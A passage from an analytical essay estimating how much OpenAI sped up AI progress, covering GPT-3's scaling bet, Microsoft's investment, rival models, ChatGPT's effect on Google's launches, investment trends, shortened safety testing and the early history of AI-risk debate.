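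Kaplan's group was not the only one to find such a law. Rae and colleagues credit another group with independently finding a power law for recurrent networks. Others could therefore have used this regularity, and the unusual step was to spend millions of dollars because of it.

OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020 after training it on 300 billion tokens. Rae and colleagues say this took ten times as much computation as earlier work. Users could get GPT-3 to do many new tasks by putting a few examples in the prompt. Rethink Priorities estimates that the final training run cost $12 million, and that all the computing for the project, including failed attempts and preliminary experiments, cost $49 million. Both figures are uncertain by a factor of about three in either direction.

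### The computing gap

OpenAI's leaders decided they needed far more computers well before they decided to use them for language. In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that massive clusters of machines were worth getting but mattered less than ideas. By June 2017 he thought 95% of progress came from being able to run big experiments quickly. Engineers had learned to run one experiment on hundreds of chips, so a lab now needed a cluster at least 10 to 100 times larger than before to compete.

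In a message of 12 July 2017, included in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Sutskever estimated that Google Brain had about 100,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computation in training, and that Facebook's lab had 15,000 to 20,000. He wrote that DeepMind gave each researcher 50 and had rented 5,000 from Google Brain for AlphaGo. OpenAI had 600. Sutskever wanted 5,000 as soon as possible, which would cost up to $12 million for the hardware and $5 million to $6 million to run it over the next year. His figures for the other labs are a competitor's guesses, and he was asking for money, but even if he had overestimated Google Brain's total tenfold, it would still have had almost 17 times as many GPUs as OpenAI.

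The rivals he wanted to catch had also helped change his mind by giving him evidence that scale worked. He cited a Google project that had used about a hundred times the usual computation to design a classifier automatically, and a Facebook paper on training one model across 256 GPUs with almost no loss of speed.

Sutskever's updates were mostly about a program that played the video game Dota 2 and a robot hand that manipulated a Rubik's cube. He predicted "convincing chatbots" within three years but did not propose using the new GPUs for language models. In January 2018, Brockman still told Musk that OpenAI's credible path was self-play, in which programs improve by competing with each other. The rivalry with Google can explain why OpenAI wanted very large computers, but its decision to use them for text owed more to the results of GPT-1 and GPT-2.

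By then Musk had lost confidence in OpenAI. On 31 January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI for Tesla, sent him a count of papers submitted to a leading conference. Google had 83, and the leading universities had 20 to 30 each. Musk forwarded the count to the other founders and wrote that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". Brockman replied that OpenAI didn't encourage its researchers to write papers, so the count was a poor measure of its work.

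Karpathy raised a more serious objection that night. He wrote that if OpenAI could not match Google's computing power but kept publishing its research, it might be making things worse, because Google could copy any advance and apply it at a larger scale. He wanted OpenAI to attach itself to Tesla and use its revenue. Musk agreed, but told Sutskever and Brockman that even with Tesla, the chance of becoming a counterweight to Google was small. They rejected the plan, and Musk left OpenAI's board in February. In December he wrote that OpenAI had a 0% chance of being relevant without a dramatic change in execution and resources. He said that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately."

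GPT-3 came out 17 months later. Musk was wrong about OpenAI's prospects, but he had allowed for a dramatic change in resources, which did happen.

### The for-profit arm and Microsoft

In March 2019 OpenAI set up OpenAI LP, a company that could take investors' money. The non-profit's board controlled it. First-round investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond the cap would go to the non-profit. In the draft announcement that Altman sent Musk, OpenAI said that the field's spending on computing was growing exponentially, that it expected to need many billions of dollars, and that it had not been able to raise that much as a non-profit.

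Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Altman again argued at the 2026 trial that only a for-profit structure could have raised enough money. As a defendant, he had an interest in saying so, but messages from the time show the same problem. In September 2017 he saw a definite path to tens of millions of dollars in donations and was unsure about more, although a philanthropist might offer about $100 million if OpenAI remained a non-profit. That sum would have covered the estimated $49 million for GPT-3's computing, so OpenAI could perhaps have paid for GPT-3 without investors if it had guessed in advance that this was the project to fund. It could hardly have paid for the larger models that followed, or for the salaries and data centre its leaders wanted. In August 2017 Brockman and Sutskever thought the data centre alone would cost about $100 million.

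Microsoft was the investor that mattered most. According to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026), Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, described the cheap cloud computing the company provided to OpenAI in 2016 as a loss leader, offered in the hope of a marketing benefit. By early 2018 OpenAI was instead renting its computers from Google, the company it had set out to counterbalance. That December Altman told Musk he was working on a deal to move to Microsoft.

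GeekWire reports the testimony of Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, and a June 2019 memo in which he and the finance chief, Amy Hood, asked their board to approve a $1 billion investment in OpenAI. Scott warned that Google had pulled ahead by using its own AI training systems and that Microsoft was "scrambling to replicate" the results. Without OpenAI, he wrote, Microsoft had "gaps in experience and talent" that would make its own programme slow and risky. He also wanted a customer whose demands would show Microsoft what to build for Azure, its cloud service. Google's own researchers already did this for Google.

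Scott's testimony is consistent with the memo, though a memo asking for $1 billion will naturally stress the danger of refusing. *Could anything but profit steer AI?* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Scott also said most people at Microsoft had been very sceptical of what OpenAI promised. Microsoft was therefore trying to catch Google with or without OpenAI, and OpenAI supplied a team that could make the attempt quickly. This weakens the idea that OpenAI started the contest between the big companies, but it strengthens the case that OpenAI affected pace, because Microsoft would probably have been slower alone.

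Microsoft announced the investment in July 2019. GeekWire reports that within six months the two companies had built an AI supercomputer, which OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

### How close were the others?

Publication dates give a misleading picture of who was ahead, most clearly in DeepMind's case. Rae and colleagues at DeepMind trained the 280-billion-parameter model Gopher for 920 hours in November and December 2020 and published their paper a year later. Rethink Priorities estimates that about nine months of that delay was deliberate, and thinks DeepMind was partly trying to keep a powerful model from spreading.

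The best public estimate of when GPT-3 finished training is October 2019, a guess by Cottier (2022) in *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, part of the same Rethink Priorities project. This fits poorly with GeekWire's account of the supercomputer, which allows for a date in early 2020, so the table gives both. Most of the release months come from *LLMs Tracker* (2023) by SCSP, an American think tank, and several of the sizes come from Last Week in AI's *GPT-3 is No Longer the Only Game in Town*. "By" marks the latest possible date, since a developer must train some version of a model before announcing it.

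| Model | Developer | Parameters | Finished training | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meena | Google | 2.6 billion | By January 2020 | January 2020 |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion | October 2019 (Cottier's guess) or early 2020 | May 2020 |
| HyperCLOVA | Naver, South Korea | 204 billion | By May 2021 | May 2021 |
| LaMDA | Google | 137 billion | A version by mid-2021 | Announced mid-2021, paper January 2022 |
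| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs, Israel | 178 billion | By August 2021 | August 2021 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 billion | December 2020 | December 2021 |
| PaLM | Google | 540 billion | By April 2022 | April 2022 |

Meena, a chatbot that Google never released to the public, is the most informative entry for judging how close Google was. Cottier gives its training computation as 1.1 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, more than a third of the roughly 3 × 10²³ used for GPT-3, which came out four months later. But GPT-3 had about 67 times as many parameters. Google's researchers had trained a small model very thoroughly, nearly the opposite of what Kaplan and colleagues recommended. They could not have followed that advice, because OpenAI published it only five days before Google announced Meena.

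### Capacity and conviction

Google had nearly everything it needed to build large language models. It had invented the transformer, designed its own training chips, and published BERT and T5. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019, told Cottier that the people who later worked on Gopher had started scaling up language models soon after he arrived, as a tool for research on making AI follow human intentions. By his account, GPT-3 did not start the work at DeepMind, though it "did add an organizational push".

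However, Irving's account doesn't show that DeepMind would have done the same without OpenAI. GPT-2 had been public for eight months when he arrived. Rae and colleagues used the transformer design from the GPT-2 paper, with two modifications, and trained Gopher on 300 billion tokens, the same number as GPT-3. DeepMind was working from OpenAI's published research, as it had in 2017 when it trained its simulated runners with OpenAI's algorithm. OpenAI also helped companies it had no dealings with. Nvidia modelled Megatron on GPT-2 and published the code, which AI21 Labs used for Jurassic-1 and Meta for its copy of GPT-3. Karpathy's warning was partly correct, since rivals did copy OpenAI's advances, but OpenAI had taken the transformer from Google in the same way.

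Google and DeepMind seem to have lacked conviction about large language models. *Book review* concludes from Mallaby's history that DeepMind underestimated scaling around 2019 and fell behind for a while as a result. According to the notes to Unsupervised Learning's *Unpacking DeepMind's Quest for SuperIntelligence with Demis Hassabis' Biographer*, Mallaby blames Hassabis's habit of spreading DeepMind's research across every promising direction instead of concentrating on one. Rethink Priorities similarly concludes that the engineers, data and computing power for a model like GPT-3 were already well within the reach of Google and DeepMind, but that they held back because they did not realise how useful such a model would be or how predictably size would improve it.

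Scepticism among research directors at other labs is the strongest reason to think that OpenAI made a difference. A lab that lacks money or chips can wait for prices to fall, but nobody can predict when a sceptical director will change their mind. Labs were still sensible to divide their effort among several areas. In 2018 OpenAI itself was working on games, robots and language, and nobody then had good evidence that language would be the most successful.

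### An estimate in months

Cottier estimated how far ahead of schedule GPT-3 was by combining three guesses at when the field would have expected such a model.

- Extending the average trend in training computation put a model of GPT-3's size in June 2022, 25 months after its actual publication. He gave this a weight of 0.3, because the average lags behind the largest models.
- Allowing for the largest models, which often use about ten times the average, moved the date to July 2020, a gap of only 2 months. This got a weight of 0.5.
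- A researcher who had trained large models at an AI safety lab thought that GPT-3 had pushed other labs in this direction about 12 months early. This got a weight of 0.2.

The weighted average is

0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 = 10.9 months,

or about 11, with a 90% confidence interval of 5 to 17 months. The result depends heavily on the weights. Most of it comes from the June 2022 date, which Cottier himself thought was too late, and without that date the average of the other two would be just under 5 months. The trend also includes OpenAI's own earlier models, so it isn't a picture of a field without OpenAI.

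Comparing GPT-3 with an actual rival gives another estimate. Gopher is the best candidate because DeepMind finished it before any other known model of similar size and capability. Gopher was trained 14 months after GPT-3 if Cottier's guess about GPT-3's training date is right, and about 10 months after if OpenAI trained GPT-3 in early 2020. The midpoint of 12 months needs to be corrected for the time DeepMind saved because of OpenAI's example and the time it lost because OpenAI had hired people from Google.

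Cottier's best guess is that knowing about GPT-3 sped up DeepMind and Google by six months, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18. Nobody has measured the loss from hiring. Sutskever and Dario Amodei, two of GPT-3's senior authors, had both worked at Google. But Alec Radford, who led the work on GPT-1 and GPT-2, came from a small start-up, and Irving took his experience of OpenAI to DeepMind. Three months seems a reasonable assumption for the net loss, and it is only an assumption. The advance is then

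12 + 6 − 3 = 15 months.

With less favourable values (a gap of 10 months, 1 month saved and 6 months lost), the estimate is 5 months. With the most favourable values (a gap of 14 months, 18 months saved and none lost), it is 32 months. Both extremes require every uncertain number to be wrong in the same direction, so a range of about half a year to two years is more plausible.

There are reasons to raise the estimate and reasons to lower it. Cottier's six months covers only the effect of GPT-3. Without OpenAI, DeepMind would also have had no GPT-2 to build on, so OpenAI probably saved it more time than that. On the other hand, training was quickly getting cheaper. Rethink Priorities estimates that Meta's final training run for its GPT-3 equivalent, OPT-175B, cost $1.7 million in 2022, about a seventh of what OpenAI had paid. As costs fell, more labs could have tried the experiment on a modest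 budget, and it is hard to believe that all of them would have waited three or four years.

Cottier also gives a lower figure for a slightly different question. He thinks that if OpenAI had not published its papers, someone else would have either discovered the scaling law or built a model with GPT-3's abilities within about six months. That is plausible for the law, which another group had already found in a different kind of network, but less so for the model, since DeepMind took seven months from GPT-3's publication to finish Gopher even with GPT-3 as an example.

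The public learned about these models later than the labs did, and OpenAI may have had a larger effect on when the public learned. OpenAI also held back. Staff told the researcher Toby Shevlane, whom Cottier cites, that they had delayed the GPT-3 paper and written it to avoid hype, while worrying that another lab would publish first. Cottier puts that delay at four months. DeepMind then held Gopher back for longer, after GPT-3 had already made the main lesson public. Without a competitor's paper to respond to, DeepMind would have had even less reason to publish, and researchers elsewhere might not have learned until 2022 what a model of this size could do.

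## How much of the race and the spending after ChatGPT was OpenAI's doing?

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, free to use, and its staff expected little of it. According to a press account quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, the launch was so quiet that many employees, including some who worked on safety, did not realise it had happened. Others bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, but it had a million users within five days.

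ChatGPT ran on a successor to GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In this method, people rate a model's answers, a second program learns to predict the ratings, and the developer adjusts the model to give answers with high predicted ratings. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023) quotes Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, who thought the underlying technology was not necessarily better than Google's or Meta's. He said OpenAI's advantage was that it had let the public use its models and had been collecting users' feedback for two years.

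Mallaby writes that OpenAI hurried the release because of a rumour that Anthropic was about to launch a chatbot. Anthropic had built one but was not about to launch it. So OpenAI was trying to beat a small lab that its own former staff had founded the year before, not Google. Musk had urged his colleagues in 2016 to overestimate their competitors, and OpenAI did so here. The rumour can explain why ChatGPT came out in November rather than weeks or months later, but OpenAI already had the model, and nothing in Mallaby's account suggests that it would have kept it private for long.

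### Chatbots that stayed in the lab

Google had a chatbot years before ChatGPT. Daniel De Freitas, a YouTube engineer, began what became Meena as a side project around 2018. Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening* reports that his team wanted to release Meena, even in a limited form, and that Google's leaders refused because it did not meet the company's principles on safety and fairness. Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, then joined the project, and the team renamed the chatbot LaMDA. He and De Freitas tried to get it into Google's voice assistant and asked for a public demonstration. They left in late 2021 and founded Character.AI, although Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, had personally asked them to stay.

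Google considered releasing a version of LaMDA in May 2022. Blake Lemoine, an engineer whom Google later fired, says the company dropped the plan when his claim that LaMDA was sentient caused controversy inside Google. In August, Google gave consumers access to a restricted version through a test app.

Google had several reasons to wait, and some had little to do with safety. In 2016 Microsoft had withdrawn its chatbot Tay in less than a day, after users provoked it into making racist remarks. Google also earned more than 80% of its revenue from advertising, and Grant and Metz explain in *The New York Times* that people who get a direct answer have less reason to click on an ad. Timnit Gebru, who helped lead Google's AI ethics team until the company dismissed her in 2020, told *The Washington Post* (reprinted in *The Philadelphia Inquirer*) that Google had lacked a strong enough business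 reason to risk its reputation.

But Google was already making the argument about responsibility four weeks before ChatGPT came out. *Google's scramble to catch up to ChatGPT may be the tech battle* (O'Brien, 2023) quotes an interview from that time with Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice president of research at Google. He said Google did not want people to be able to produce material in bulk without any controls, and that it would not be responsible for Google to be the one driving that. He can't have invented this as an excuse after ChatGPT succeeded, though Google may still have had the commercial motive.

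OpenAI's founders set out to be more careful than Google, but seven years later Google was more cautious about releases. OpenAI's defenders would dispute that Google's approach was more careful. They argue that a developer can learn what harm a system does only by letting the public use it, with limits on the most predictable misuse.

Other companies had released similar systems before ChatGPT. Meta put out BlenderBot in August 2022, and its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later said that people found it boring "because it was made safe". In November Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days of criticism. Character.AI, also launched in 2022, let people talk to imitations of famous figures. None of these products alarmed Google's management, so a public chatbot alone was not enough to start the rush. ChatGPT was useful for many more things than these products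 and offended people less often than Microsoft's chatbot Tay had.

### Google's response

*Google faces chatbot challenge to search dominance* (Hemmadi, 2022) summarised the first reports of Google's "code red" on 21 December, three weeks after ChatGPT's launch. Pichai had changed the priorities of many groups. Google reassigned staff from research, Trust and Safety and other departments to work on new AI products until a conference in May. Larry Page and Sergey Brin returned to meet executives several times in December.

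Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, the day before a Microsoft event about adding OpenAI's technology to Bing. It opened Bard to the public in March and merged Google Brain with DeepMind in April. In *Inside Google's big AI shuffle*, Patel introduced the merger by describing ChatGPT and the new threat from Microsoft, and Pichai has listed it among the steps Google took to speed up after ChatGPT. Around the same time, Hassabis told Mallaby, "This is wartime", and said that OpenAI and Microsoft had parked their tanks on the lawn.

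Hassabis named two companies, OpenAI and Microsoft, but the dates suggest that ChatGPT alone was enough to set off Google's code red. Google declared it in December, and Microsoft announced its larger investment in OpenAI only in January. Microsoft, which had been trying to catch Google since at least 2019, then made the threat to search much more believable. It could reach customers at once through its office software and through Bing, which competed directly with Google's main business. O'Brien reported at the time that ChatGPT by itself was too inaccurate and too expensive to run to endanger Google's search business.

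Mallaby concludes that once consumers had taken to ChatGPT, "the incentives for gradualism crumbled". Hidden Forces' *The God Machine*, a podcast with Mallaby, presents the release as ending any remaining hope for the singleton scenario. That hope was already faint, since Google had competitors and had refused DeepMind its independence. As a result of the release, Hassabis also became responsible for Google's consumer chatbot, though he had wanted to spend longer on scientific systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

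OpenAI has since become alarmed by Google in turn. In December 2025 Altman sent OpenAI's staff his own "code red" memo because Google's Gemini models were catching up. Goldman (2025) reports that he promised a new model the following week and said it beat Gemini 3 in internal tests, but admitted that ChatGPT needed major improvements. By then each company had enough reason to hurry because of competition from the other, whoever had started the race. Hassabis told Axios (2025) that the more AI development becomes a race, the harder it is to keep AI safe, and Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) reports that he still feared a "race to the bottom" among the leading labs.

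### How long would Google have waited?

The Times of India's *Google AI CEO Demis Hassabi on how ChatGPT 'launch' in November 2022* quotes Hassabis as telling the interviewer Cleo Abram in 2026 that, before ChatGPT, the leading labs had "fairly equivalent systems at the time". An unofficial transcript by Versolexis does not contain this phrase. In the transcript he makes the weaker claim that his company, like the other leading labs, was "playing around with" such systems, and that OpenAI scaled its version and released it. Google seems to have had a language model as good as OpenAI's but not an equally good product. The novelist Robin Sloan, who tested a Google writing assistant based on LaMDA, told O'Brien that it raised his expectations and then disappointed him in countless small ways.

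NDTV's *We Were Working On Chatbot Too* quotes Pichai as saying in October 2025 that "in a different world" Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line". He said the version Google had in 2022 still had many problems, and people would not have accepted it from Google. He also said ChatGPT had excited him because he knew "the window had shifted". People had shown that they would put up with a chatbot that made mistakes.

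The code red probably saved Google some time, although Pichai's estimate implies that it saved almost none. He says Google would have launched in a few months anyway, and it opened Bard to the public less than four months after ChatGPT appeared. But Google reassigned whole teams and shortened its reviews, and it is hard to see how that saved no time. Pichai's remark about the shifted window also suggests that ChatGPT sped up the launch, because the reaction to it had removed one of the main reasons for holding back. He also had an interest in making Google's delay sound short.

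A longer estimate is easy to defend. Google's leaders turned down requests to release the chatbot in 2020 and 2021, and they cancelled the plan for 2022. After refusing for nearly three years, they might have refused for another one or two. But Lemoine said that Google had planned a full release for the end of 2022, and Google was not the only company that might have released a chatbot. Anthropic had a similar one ready. Character.AI was already collecting feedback from its users, and Shazeer said that engagement rose by more than 30% the first time the company applied it.

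If OpenAI had existed but kept ChatGPT private, a comparable product would probably have come out three to 18 months later. The shorter half of that range is more likely, because any of several companies could have released one. These estimates are judgements based on the record.

If OpenAI had never existed, the delay would have been longer, because Anthropic would not have existed in its actual form and the field would have learned later how much scaling improves language models. But the estimated delay of roughly 15 months for GPT-3 should not simply be added on top. Google published Meena four months before OpenAI published GPT-3, so Google's chatbot did not begin as a copy of OpenAI's work.

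Hassabis has mentioned a much larger number. He told Abram that, ideally, the best scientists would have built AGI together, on the model of the physics laboratory CERN, and understood each step before taking the next, which might have taken "a decade or even two decades longer". He was comparing what happened with an ideal that would also have required Google, Meta and Microsoft to stop competing, so the number isn't his estimate of how much OpenAI alone sped things up. He also saw benefits in the faster route, since the public can use systems only three to six months behind those in the labs, and millions of users find faults that no internal test would reveal.

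### Where the money went

Investment in AI companies fell in the year after ChatGPT's release. The longest consistent record is Stanford HAI's series of company deals, which begins in 2013. Stanford HAI's *The 2025 AI Index Report* (2025) gives the 2024 total and puts it at more than 13 times the 2014 total. *Global Corporate Investment Value Trends in AI 2013-2024* (Ridwan, 2026) reports a 25.5% rise from 2023 to 2024, and Oninvest's *Who will be out of work* reports a roughly fortyfold rise from 2013 to 2025. The values marked "about" in the table are calculated from growth rates like these.

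| Year | Investment worldwide, billions of dollars | Change on the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | about 14.5 | |
| 2014 | about 19 | up about a third |
| 2015 | 25.4 | up about a third |
| 2016 | 33.8 | up a third |
| 2021 | 360.7 | |
| 2022 | about 250 | down about 30% |
| 2023 | about 201 | down about a fifth |
| 2024 | 252.3 | up 25.5% |
| 2025 | 581.7 | up 131% |

The 2025 total, three years after ChatGPT's release, is by far the highest in the series. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) attributes the surge mainly to private investment, which rose by 127.5%. Companies working on generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, received nearly half of that investment.

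The series leaves out the large technology companies' spending on their own data centres. Our World in Data's *Global external corporate deals involving AI companies, by type* (2026), which republishes the series in constant 2021 dollars, says the series covers only deals in privately held AI companies.

Spending on data centres also took more than a year to rise after ChatGPT's release. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta together reported capital spending of roughly $150 billion in 2022, about the same in 2023, and roughly $230 billion in 2024. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that they had spent $410 billion in 2025 and planned about $725 billion for 2026. Although the total was flat in 2023, Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, spent more than in 2022, while Amazon, whose figure includes warehouses as well as data centres, spent less.

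### Testing for a break in the trend

To find out whether ChatGPT changed the growth of investment, an economist would first take the logarithm of each year's total, because a quantity that grows by a constant percentage becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The next step is to fit an equation such as

ln(I) = a + b·t + c·D + d·D·(t − 2022)

where I is the investment in year t, and D is 0 up to 2022 and 1 afterwards. The coefficient b is the growth that was already under way. The coefficient c measures a one-off jump, and d measures a lasting change in the growth rate. If ChatGPT made investment grow faster from then on, d should be positive. If it only moved some spending forward, c would be positive and d would be zero or negative, as investment fell back towards its old path.

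The date of the break has to be fixed in advance, because someone who first finds the year the trend changes and then looks for an event in that year will nearly always find one. Repeating the test with false dates, such as 2018 or 2020, provides a further check. If these show breaks as large as the one in 2022, the method is mostly picking up ordinary ups and downs.

For ChatGPT there are only three full years after the release, and the equation uses two coefficients to describe them. That leaves almost nothing with which to tell a real change from chance. It is more instructive to project the earlier trend forward by hand. For example, investment grew from $25.4 billion to about $250 billion between 2015 and 2022, an average of about 39% a year. Three more years at that rate would have brought it to

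250 × 1.39³ ≈ $670 billion,

so the actual $581.7 billion in 2025 was below the trend. Other starting and ending years give quite different answers.

| Years that set the trend | Growth a year | Projection for 2023 | Projection for 2025 | Actual 2025 total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–2016 | 33% | $253 billion | $450 billion | 29% above |
| 2015–2022 | 39% | $350 billion | $670 billion | 13% below |
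| 2015–2021 | 56% | $870 billion | $2,100 billion | 72% below |

The projection from 2015–2021 is the least reliable, because it ends at the peak of a boom in which borrowing was almost free. The projection from 2013–2016 leaves out five years of growth well before ChatGPT. The middle row seems the fairest, and it shows no sign that ChatGPT raised the growth rate. 2023 was below the trend in all three.

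This doesn't show that ChatGPT had no effect on investment, because other things changed at the same time. The American central bank raised its interest rate from near zero in March 2022 to more than 5% in 2023, which made investors less willing to pay for distant profits. Technology shares were falling, and Google laid off 12,000 employees in January 2023. ChatGPT could have kept investment from falling further, which a simple trend line would miss. There is also a bias in the other direction, because ChatGPT gave companies a reason to call themselves AI companies, which raises the total without any new activity.

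Stanford's index for 2024 reported that private investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, while total AI investment fell. High interest rates can't explain this difference, because all the start-ups faced the same rates that year. This is the best evidence in the investment figures that ChatGPT changed where investors put their money. But some of the rise was investment in OpenAI itself. DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion, which make images from written descriptions, had also drawn attention to the field in 2022, before ChatGPT came out. By then, former Google researchers had already founded companies around large language models, including Cohere and Adept.

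By 2025 the growth had spread well beyond generative AI. AI to ROI's *The 2026 Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) reports that generative AI companies raised $170.9 billion that year. Subtracting this from the total leaves about $411 billion, roughly twice the comparable figure for 2024. Some of the companies that raised the remaining money may sell chips, power or software to the firms that build chatbots. The investment figures alone don't show how much of the growth came from this indirect demand and how much would have happened without chatbots.

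### What share prices add

Share prices react within days, so they can be used to test the effect of an event more precisely than yearly totals. In an event study, researchers calculate how a share normally moves with the market, usually from several months of earlier prices, and then measure the part of its return that this relationship does not predict:

abnormal return = R − (α + β·M)

R is the share's return on a given day and M is the market's return. The researchers use the earlier prices to estimate α, the share's usual return when the market doesn't move, and β, the share's sensitivity to the market.

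In *Generative AI and Firm Values*, Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023) ranked American companies by how much of their employees' work generative AI might do. They found that after ChatGPT's release, the more exposed companies' shares returned about 0.4% a day more than those of the less exposed. Investors evidently learned something from ChatGPT that they thought would affect profits.

This evidence is less precise than it looks. OpenAI's own staff did not foresee ChatGPT's success, so the news reached investors gradually in the weeks after its release, and a study covering those weeks also picks up whatever else happened in them. A deeper problem is that the price change measures how surprised investors were that such a chatbot existed. They would have been about as surprised if Google had launched a similar one in the spring, so the study can't show how much of the change depended on OpenAI.

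Investors' reaction to Bard, Google's answer to ChatGPT, is more informative about the race. On 8 February 2023 Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value after reporters noticed an error in promotional material for the chatbot. That was more than it would cost to train a great many models. Investors were now judging Google against a competitor, which put its chief executive under a kind of pressure that had hardly existed three months earlier.

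### Computing power and ability

Training computation gives the clearest evidence of whether progress sped up after ChatGPT's release at the end of 2022. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If ChatGPT had raised that rate, growth should have been faster in 2023 or 2024, but it stayed about the same. This suggests that the labs were already increasing computation about as fast as they could.

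However, keeping up a constant growth rate in training computation gets more expensive every year. If computation grows fivefold a year while its unit cost falls by 40%, the cost of the largest training run triples each year (5 × 0.6 = 3). Starting from the estimated $12 million for GPT-3's final run in 2020, it would reach about $108 million in 2022, $970 million in 2024 and $8.7 billion in 2026. The 40% is an assumption, and the real costs will differ, but the cost would multiply each year at any plausible rate of decline. A research lab funded by donations could not have kept this up for long.

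OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore continue only if investors or customers paid much more than before, and ChatGPT led both to do so. Google could have paid for the whole path from its advertising business, since even $8.7 billion would have been about 3% of Alphabet's 2022 revenue of nearly $283 billion. Its managers had been slow to see why they should, and ChatGPT gave them a reason. The release probably helped to keep an existing trend going, with more companies following it, but did not make the trend steeper.

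Epoch AI also combines results from many tests into a single index of what models can do. It found that the best score on the index began to rise faster in April 2024, about 16 months after ChatGPT. That delay fits the idea that increased spending caused the faster rise, since a company has to order chips, install them and train a model before the results appear. But if any delay between one and three years is allowed, almost every later improvement can be connected to ChatGPT.

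Another possible explanation for the faster progress is that labs were learning around that time to train "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1, in September 2024. If that method caused much of the speedup, OpenAI contributed to it through research, and ChatGPT's commercial success mattered mainly because it paid for the research. But o1 came out five months after the date Epoch AI gives for the speedup, so the method can't be the whole explanation unless that date is off by several months.

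### Secrecy and testing

Google also became more secretive. *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up* reports that its researchers now needed additional approval to publish relevant AI work. Jeff Dean, the head of research, announced the change at a quarterly meeting. Many employees welcomed it because they hoped it would help Google regain its lead. Others feared that competitors would beat them to publishing discoveries, or that managers would use the rule to bury awkward findings, such as those in the 2020 paper on the dangers of large language models that Gebru co-wrote.

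ChatGPT clearly prompted this rule, but the move towards secrecy began earlier. DeepMind had held back its paper on Gopher in 2021, and Sutskever had written in 2016 that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. In March 2023 OpenAI published a technical report on GPT-4 that left out the model's size and the computation used to train it, citing both competition and safety. Such secrecy eases Karpathy's old worry about rivals copying published work, but outside researchers lose the chance to find problems.

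The evidence on safety testing at Google is good for early 2023 and thinner afterwards. In January 2023 *The New York Times* described an internal Google presentation about a "Green Lane", which pushed the employees who check whether technology is fair and ethical to approve products faster. Google also planned to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept. Deccan Herald's reprint of the report also says that for some products the company would try to curb problems such as hate speech and misinformation rather than prevent them. At Meta, employees circulated memos urging managers to speed up approvals.

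These documents were written at the time, and they link a lower standard at a named company directly to ChatGPT, but they do not show how much testing Google dropped. Some of its engineers had complained for years that reviews blocked good products out of fear of bad publicity, so there was already pressure to shorten them. Gebru doubted that the reviews had ever had much influence, saying of her team, "If we were lucky, we'd get invited to a meeting."

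In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, citing anonymous people who had tested OpenAI's models, that staff and outside groups now had days for checks that had earlier taken months. GPT-4 was tested for about six months before its release in March 2023, and one tester said some of its dangerous abilities were found only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient. A shorter test can be better if it is mostly automated, but automation doesn't help with a danger that nobody has yet thought to test for.

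OpenAI tested GPT-4 at length during the same months in which ChatGPT caused panic at Google. It could take that time because nobody else was close to releasing anything as good. ChatGPT's success helped to end that advantage, and OpenAI's testing periods shrank once Google and others had caught up.

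## Did OpenAI make AI risk easier to talk about?

Scientists discussed whether machines might escape human control long before OpenAI existed. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports that about half of those who answered his question on an eventual "takeover" by intelligent machines thought the risk negligible, and most of the rest thought it substantial.

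OpenAI therefore can't have introduced the subject, but it may have widened the Overton window, the range of opinions people can voice in public without being dismissed.

### What people could already say in 2015

Shane Legg lectured on the safety of advanced AI in 2009, the year before he co-founded DeepMind. In 2011 he told an interviewer that he considered AI the number one risk of the century. The founders took the danger seriously enough to make an ethics board a condition of DeepMind's sale to Google, but the board met in private and did not convince outsiders of the danger.

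The public argument changed in 2014, when the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. He argued that a machine far more capable than people might pursue almost any goal at their expense, and that its makers might get only one chance to give it the right goal. Musk recommended the book, called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and compared building it to summoning a demon. The physicist Stephen Hawking and three other scientists warned in a newspaper article that success in creating AI might be the last event in human history.

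In January 2015 the non-profit Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking for research on how to make AI safe and beneficial. DeepMind's three founders signed it. The letter mentioned "pitfalls" but not extinction, which may be why so many working researchers signed. *Timeline of AI safety* dates the start of the field's "mainstreaming" to 2013, two years before OpenAI's founding. Fast and Horvitz (2017) examined 30 years of *New York Times* articles on AI and found that worries about losing control of it had grown in the years before 2016, although coverage overall was consistently more optimistic than pessimistic.

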